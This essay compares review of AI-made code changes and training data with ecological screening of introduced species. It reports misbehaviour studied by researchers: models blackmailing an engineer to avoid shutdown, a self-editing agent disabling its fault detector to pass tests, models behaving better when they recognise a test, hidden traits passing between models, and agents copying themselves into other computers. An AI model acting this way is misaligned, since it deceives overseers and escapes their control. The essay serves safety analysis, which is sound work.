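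*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied chains of models in which each learned from the one before. If a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones. A company could therefore pick up a trait from a model it had never used by training on data written by that model's student.

### When traits fail to pass

Subliminal learning often fails. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), it works most reliably when teacher and student come from the same original model, although transfer between different models is possible when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Using a teacher from another developer should therefore reduce the risk, but it doesn't remove it.

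The effect also depends on the training method. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. A setting called the rank determines how complex the add-on can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was weak or absent when the rank was too low or too high, and that it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. The rank with the strongest effect varied by trait. It was 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for a preference for eagles, while a preference for dolphins did not pass at any rank.

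Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B and suggested that the vulnerability might be avoidable. But they trained every student at rank 8, where Nief and colleagues saw only a weak effect for eagles in Qwen. Ministral could be resistant, or the effect could be stronger at a different rank.

The title of Nief and colleagues' paper also claims more than the experiments can show. They studied small models with downloadable parameters, while Cloud and colleagues' strongest results came from larger OpenAI models trained through the company's service. OpenAI did not disclose the training method, and according to van der Weijden and colleagues, the service is no longer available for those models. So it is still unclear whether training all the parameters would prevent the effect in large models.

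The instructions a model receives in use can also switch the effect on or off. Nief and colleagues trained one student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Each training example included a standard opening instruction that called the model ChatGPT. When they later asked the student about animals using the same opening, 97.9% of answers contained "wolf". The figure was 13.0% with no opening instruction and 0.9% with one that called the model Qwen.

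Many hidden traits would therefore never show in practice. But a tester who used only the Qwen opening would have approved a model that produced text about wolves almost constantly under another opening. Laboratory host-range tests can similarly misjudge what an insect will eat outdoors. A company could make this mistake if it tests a model under one set of instructions and sells it to customers who write their own.

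Looking inside the model may work better than reading its training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the effect to a single direction, a consistent shift in the numbers a model uses to represent text. Removing that direction from the student eliminated nearly all of the effect. However, the researchers knew which trait they had given the teacher. A reviewer looking for an unknown trait would first have to find the right direction.

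### Training that improves a test score

If reading the data is not enough, a developer can test how the trained model behaves, but the result may be misleading if the training data resembles the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic study of this problem, mostly with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The test placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

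Researchers first had Claude write thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Sonnet 4 on examples in which the AI behaved well. They then compared this with training on conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
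| The same kind of dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of those | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows scored about the same on the test, but they differed in a separate automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues ran across a wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while training on the advice data gave the best overall result. The researchers warned that training on cases like those in the test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

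There is some evidence of this in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. In situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

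The first two sets of dilemmas also show that checking individual examples may reveal little. The AI behaved acceptably in both, so a reviewer looking for bad behaviour would have had no reason to reject either, yet one set cut misbehaviour to 15% and the other to 3%. The effect of the advice data also depended on how Claude wrote it. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, misbehaviour on the test rose from about 1% to 19%.

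The data in these experiments was meant to improve the model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that AI-written training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

AI agents can now design the training as well as write the data. In an August 2026 study by Anthropic, agents devised ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best method also worked in a separate behavioural audit and on a model 4.5 times larger, which makes it less likely that the agents had only found a way to raise the original scores. But Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive later training on other tasks.

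Kutasov and colleagues tested how long their gains lasted in a model of the same class as Haiku. Improvements from training on documents about Anthropic's principles survived a further round of reinforcement learning. That round was also meant to make the model less harmful, so it was an easier test than later training for an unrelated purpose, such as writing better code.

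## Which lessons carry over to the review of AI-made changes

Nobody seems to have tested a screening method from ecology on AI-made changes. The case for borrowing lessons from ecology therefore rests on analogy, and each lesson is only as strong as the similarity behind it. Several researchers have compared AI systems with living things, but they mostly had in mind systems that might reproduce, unlike a patch to a payroll program.

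### Advocates and critics of the comparison

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), examines the conditions under which AI systems could undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people define success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. The paper suggests that some current methods are gradually moving towards the ecosystem kind, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that edits its own code.

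The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that largely decided which versions of that agent had offspring. He calls such systems domesticated and compares their many developers and users to the farmers who each bred crops for their own purposes. He accepts that an AI system reproducing in the wild would be dangerous and hard to stamp out, and he supports banning the release of one. The two sides mainly disagree about how close such a system is.

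Boudry seems right that the Darwin Gödel Machine is a case of domestication, but that offers a reviewer limited reassurance. People also chose and bred pasture plants, and most of the kinds in Driscoll and colleagues' survey were weeds somewhere. People set every test for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and one version still got a perfect score by disabling its fault detector.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argued that breeding AI systems can go wrong because people can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, which may not reveal a rare catastrophic failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing genetics. That's true, but a breeder's mistake about a puppy affects only one dog, and a company may be running a million copies of a misjudged model within a week.

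*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes the closest thing to a WRA for AI. The assessment would check whether an AI system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, whether anything alters them, whether rewards or competition select among the variants, and whether the system can reach outside resources such as cloud computers. The WRA's designers could test their questions on 370 plants with known histories, but Rana and Singh had no comparable collection, and their letter contains no data. Their questions also suit whole systems better than single changes, since an ordinary patch could get five "no" answers however harmful it was.

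In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derived three indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems to illustrate how AI risk might be assessed this way. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the differences between biological and AI risks are more compelling than the similarities. That essay is about disease and biological weapons, so it does not settle whether weeds are a useful analogy for AI risk.

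### Agents that are safe only in small numbers

Some species die out when rare but grow when numerous, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) applies this idea to misaligned AI agents that break into computers to run more agents.

In their model, a group of N agents makes one joint attempt in each period and succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds an average of κ new agents for each existing one. Over the same period, the group loses a fraction μ of its members, for example because defenders shut them down. The group therefore grows when

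p(N) > μ ÷ κ

A larger group can search more routes into a computer, though with diminishing returns. The model gives its chance of success as

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N ÷ N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents that somebody has tested, and β measures how much collaboration helps.

Crawley and Tanaka give the example of a laboratory that tests a group of 16 agents. The agents succeed 10% of the time, and the group would need a 20% success rate to grow. With β at 0.035, doubling the group to 32 raises the rate only to about 12%, so the laboratory might reasonably conclude that the agents are safe. But a group of more than about 463 would grow, even though no individual agent would be more capable.

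That threshold is very sensitive to β. It would be about 86 agents if β were 0.07, and about 13,400 if β were 0.0175. A laboratory could easily confuse a β of 0.07 with one of 0.035, because a group of 32 would succeed 14% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. Telling those two rates apart would take about a thousand attempts.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not show that today's agents are near such a threshold. They also assume that defenders remove the same fraction of agents from a group of any size, but a large group may be easier to notice. An ordinary code change doesn't copy itself, so it has no growth threshold. It can still be harmless at small scale but harmful at large scale, as Bun's filename limit was.

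### Where the likeness holds

An AI-made change usually has no record elsewhere, because nobody has used it before. In this respect it is more like a newly bred pasture grass than a plant that has already invaded three countries. The study of pines suggests that a screen may be much less accurate without such a record. A reviewer can use the record of the model that wrote the change instead, but people adopt a new model because it behaves differently from the old one. The Anthropic agent that asked another agent to push its fix did so after a model upgrade, when its earlier good behaviour no longer reliably predicted what it would do.

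In both fields, context can matter more than the species or the code itself. The cactus moth did no lasting harm to other plants in Australia, which has no native prickly pears, but it killed native cacti in Florida. In Rahman and colleagues' data, a file's size and recent history predicted later edits better than the words in the code did. This is weaker evidence than the moth's case because most edits are harmless, but a reviewer could still easily look up which files a change affects before reading it closely.

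Harm is probably rare in both fields, though the figures for code are rough. Xia and Miller found that bug fixes had altered 4.0% of AI-written lines after 180 days, and many of those bugs were presumably minor. If serious harm is much rarer than that, most changes that an imperfect screen rejects will be harmless, as with plants.

Harm from introduced species and AI-made changes can also come late, but the causes only partly overlap. Programs have no equivalent of the years a tree needs to mature. The more useful comparison is with harm that occurs only after something else changes. A fig tree can't spread until the wasp that pollinates it arrives, and the unsafe system command in hysteria2 would have done no harm until it received text from an untrusted source.

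Finally, plants, insects and code can all do harm indirectly, by affecting other species or programs. The researchers who tested the knapweed gall flies checked what the flies would eat but did not consider their predators. A code reviewer who runs only the changed program's own tests makes a similar omission. Dependencies are easier to trace in software, because most projects list the packages they use and a tool can read those lists, whereas nobody had a list of everything that might eat a gall fly larva. But package lists would not show some dependencies, such as a script that reads another program's log file and fails when somebody rewords a message, or a model trained on another model's output.

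### Where it breaks down

Code is much easier to experiment on than a plant. A team can often restore the previous version of a program in minutes, while people rarely eradicate an established weed. A team can also run a thousand isolated copies of the new version for 30 days, which gives 82 machine-years of use. This is a good substitute for waiting if faults appear in proportion to use, but a poor one if they appear only after something else changes, such as the version of another package.

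People and AI systems can also read code, so a screen can identify the fault itself, while the WRA can only score a plant's resemblance to known weeds. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found an estimated 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be of high or critical severity. By comparison, at a realistic base rate, only about 6% of the plants that the WRA kept out would have become weeds.

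This comparison makes the AI screen look better than it is. The model searched existing code for any flaw it could find, so the result does not measure how many flaws it missed or how well it would judge a new change. Anthropic also counts a flaw as real even if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because it is in code that attackers can't normally reach.

Some faults are hard to recognise even when a reviewer can read the whole program. Logic bugs, in which a program breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes four ways of using language models to find these bugs, of which the simplest worked best.

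Unlike a weed, code spreads by reuse rather than reproduction. Automatic updates can carry a faulty version of a popular package to thousands of companies overnight, faster than any weed spreads, but the package's maintainers can withdraw it the next morning. AI systems that copy themselves would be harder to stop. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems have copied themselves, in one case by breaking into other computers through security flaws.

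Errors from one model also tend to recur in many changes. Suppose 50 harmful changes reach a screen that catches 80% of them. If the faults are unrelated, the screen will miss about 10, and rarely more than 16. If all 50 come from one recurring fault in the same model, the average number missed is still 10, but there could be a 20% chance of missing all 50. Using a copy of the same model as the reviewer probably increases this risk, because it may miss the same faults. But once somebody finds one of these faults, they know what to search for in the other changes.

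A plant can't tell a quarantine glasshouse from a field, but a capable AI system may recognise a test and behave better in it. A model that behaves well only in situations resembling a test is unsafe whatever the reason, so a reviewer has much the same problem even if Boudry is right that language models only appear to deceive, with no selfish aim. The difference between a model's behaviour in tests and elsewhere can arise without any intent, as it did when Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on dilemmas resembling the test. A coding model could similarly learn to write patches that satisfy the tests it expects.

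The base rate is also less stable. The share of weeds among proposed plants probably changes slowly, but each new model could sharply alter both the share of harmful code changes and the types of fault. A team may have replaced a model twice before it has a year of results from it.

### Proof as an alternative to prediction

For some kinds of harm, a reviewer can rely on a formal proof instead of a prediction. Such a proof can show that a program has a stated property for every input of a given kind, and a small program checks each step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude wrote such proofs about the security of 123 open-source libraries, working from their compiled code. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

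The project began with existing fuzz tests, each covering one entry point of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a general statement that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them. The work took a few weeks. The proofs cover every input under that limit, including the vast majority that even years of fuzzing would leave untested.

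However, the guarantee applies only to those entry points on a modelled computer with a particular type of processor, a fixed amount of memory and one thread of execution. A library could satisfy it and still return wrong answers, or fail when two threads run at once.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that have been proved. Reviewers don't need to check the proof, but they do have to trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker. Proving properties of the compiled code removes the need to trust that the compiler translated the program correctly. It should also help with faults like the one in Bun, where a necessary instruction disappeared from the release version, because the proof would apply to the program that users run.

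Keles also thinks correctness gets harder to define for software closer to the user. An engineer can state exactly what a database must do, but not what makes a user interface good.

AI systems can write both a proof and the formal statement to be proved, so errors can also enter through the statement. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). An AI system restated the claim in formal language but restricted x to natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the restated claim was true only because it did not apply to any value of x.

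The same thing can happen with real programs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, describe a team that asked Claude for a formal description of part of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original paper on the method Etcd uses. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. Descriptions from leading models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the code. One partial remedy is to run the formal description and the real program on the same generated inputs and compare the results.

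Nearly all the surprises in host-range testing came from plants that nobody had tested. Proofs carry a similar risk, because people may not think to prove the property that matters. Proof is therefore strongest against direct harms that people can define in advance, such as crashes and memory errors, and weakest against indirect ones.

### A worked example with assumed figures

Laboratories have published few of the figures needed to calculate how well a screen of AI-made changes works, so every number in this example is an assumption. A screen with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity examines 10,000 changes. The second column shows the results if a better model made half as many harmful changes.

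| | 0.5% of changes harmful | 0.25% of changes harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Harmless changes flagged | 498 | 499 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Harmful changes missed | 10 | 5 |

At the higher rate, the screen flags about 538 changes, of which 40 are harmful, and misses 10 harmful ones. If a person spends half an hour on each flag, the review takes 269 hours, or just under seven hours per harmful change found. That is worth the time if one harmful change could take down a large service. But at 30,000 changes a day, Anthropic's September peak, the same screen would flag about 1,600 changes a day, enough to occupy about 100 full-time reviewers.

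Rejecting every flagged change without a closer look would make sense only if a harmful change did at least 12 or 13 times as much harm as a harmless one did good. A second reviewer who was as accurate as the first, but whose mistakes were unrelated, could reduce the 498 false alarms to about 25, but would also clear 8 of the 40 harmful changes.

With the better model, one flag in 26 is right, down from one in 13. The code has become safer, but the screen looks less useful, and tired reviewers may start approving flagged changes without reading them carefully.

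The 10 missed changes are hidden among more than 9,000 good ones. Suppose each has the same chance of surfacing every day, and half surface within 438 days. The share that surfaces within t days is then

1 − 2^(−t ÷ 438)

which is about 5% after 30 days. A month's trial would therefore reveal, on average, about half of one harmful change. Finding nine of the ten would take about four years. With the median lifetime of more than four years that Blessing and colleagues found in cryptographic libraries, a month would reveal only about 1%.

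### Review measures and their costs

**Stricter defaults.** Australia keeps out new plants by default. A software team can't do the same with code changes, because every change is new. It could apply a stricter default where a model has no track record, such as its first edits to a payment system or its first month after an upgrade. The Claude Code team already does something like this by always requiring a person to approve changes to some parts of the code.

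While good changes wait for review, their benefits are lost. Boudry makes this objection to precaution in general, pointing to countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Delaying a security fix could likewise do more harm than releasing a flawed one. Boudry was responding to Müller and colleagues, who had argued that people should plan for the worst outcome when experts think AI could cause society to collapse. Their argument is a reasonable basis for strict rules on agents that copy themselves, but planning for the worst would be excessive for a patch to a photo app, where a team can compare the likely harms and benefits.

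**Trial length should match the lag.** A five-year trial would have missed 19 of the 23 Hawaiian invaders, and a 30-day trial would miss about 95% of the hidden flaws in the example. A trial is more useful when a team chooses its length to catch a particular kind of fault. For example, a trial of a payroll change should run through the end of a month and of a tax year. Testers can often simulate both dates by changing the computer's clock.

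Longer trials delay useful changes, and the surrounding software may have changed by the time a trial ends. These problems make it impractical to run a long trial of each change when there are thousands a day. Long trials are more practical for a new model or a large set of training data, because developers release these less often.

A team can release a change in stages, giving it to a small group of users first and expanding the group if nothing goes wrong. Crawley and Tanaka recommend a similar approach for AI agents, which they call population pacing. It involves gradually increasing the number of agents in a controlled environment, measuring how their abilities grow, and re-estimating the threshold for each new model. Published tests seem to fall well short of this. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published data on groups of agents doing cybersecurity-related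 tasks stop at 16 agents.

Staging means supporting two versions at once, and a small first group can miss uncommon problems. A fault that affects one project in 1,000 has a 74% chance of affecting none of the first 300. Including some unusually large or complicated projects in the first group would help, and might have exposed Bun's filename limit earlier.

**Provenance records.** Hidden traits can pass from one model to another through training data, so a developer needs to know which models wrote that data and which earlier models those were derived from. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, merged models and settings. For code, a useful record would include the model version, its instructions and the reviewer. If one change turned out to be faulty, the team could find every other change by the same version.

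Collecting such records automatically should take fairly little effort, although storing prompts could expose confidential information. The bigger problem is that developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so the records will be incomplete and a missing label will be poor evidence that a person wrote the code.

Monitoring can catch harm that nobody predicted if somebody took measurements before the release, as biologists had for Platte thistle. For code, the equivalent would be recording crashes, errors and speed in the programs that depend on the changed program.

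Anthropic's agents already investigate alerts from its live systems. Alerts probably work better for sudden failures than for slow deterioration. A company may also never see harm that happens on somebody else's computers. It could ask customers to share more data, but many would have good reasons to refuse.

A team won't know whether it can remove a change quickly until it has tried. Rana and Singh propose signed versions of agents that their developer can revoke, along with shutdown tests that the developer specifies in advance. A software team could practise by occasionally rolling back a release that is working normally, though this would cause some disruption.

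A change gets harder to remove as other people build on it. GitHub's data showed that many projects are slow to install fixes to the packages they use, and a company that has trained a model on flawed data may have to train it again. Restoring an old version also doesn't undo damage already done, such as the theft of customers' passwords. Agents that spread by themselves would be even harder to remove. Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes with approval, warn that imperfect controls would favour the agents best at evading them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

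The people who scored plants in the original test of the WRA knew the plants' reputations, which could have biased their scores. A software team could avoid this problem by hiding known faults among the ordinary changes it gives to human or AI reviewers. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 hidden faults, their measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

Checking a random sample of accepted changes would be more realistic than using hidden faults, but much less efficient. In the worked example, a sample of 300 would contain no harmful changes 73% of the time. But hidden faults tend to resemble faults people already know about, so reviewers may do better on them than on new ones. The team also has to remove all the hidden faults before release.

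Anthropic's use of outside security firms is a step toward this, but those firms checked only the flaws that its model reported, so their checks don't measure sensitivity. Clinton's estimate for the bugs behind past incidents is about sensitivity, but it didn't come from a blind test. Anthropic could mix those bugs with harmless changes from the same period and give them to reviewers who don't know which are which. That would measure both sensitivity and specificity, at least for the kinds of fault that have already caused incidents.
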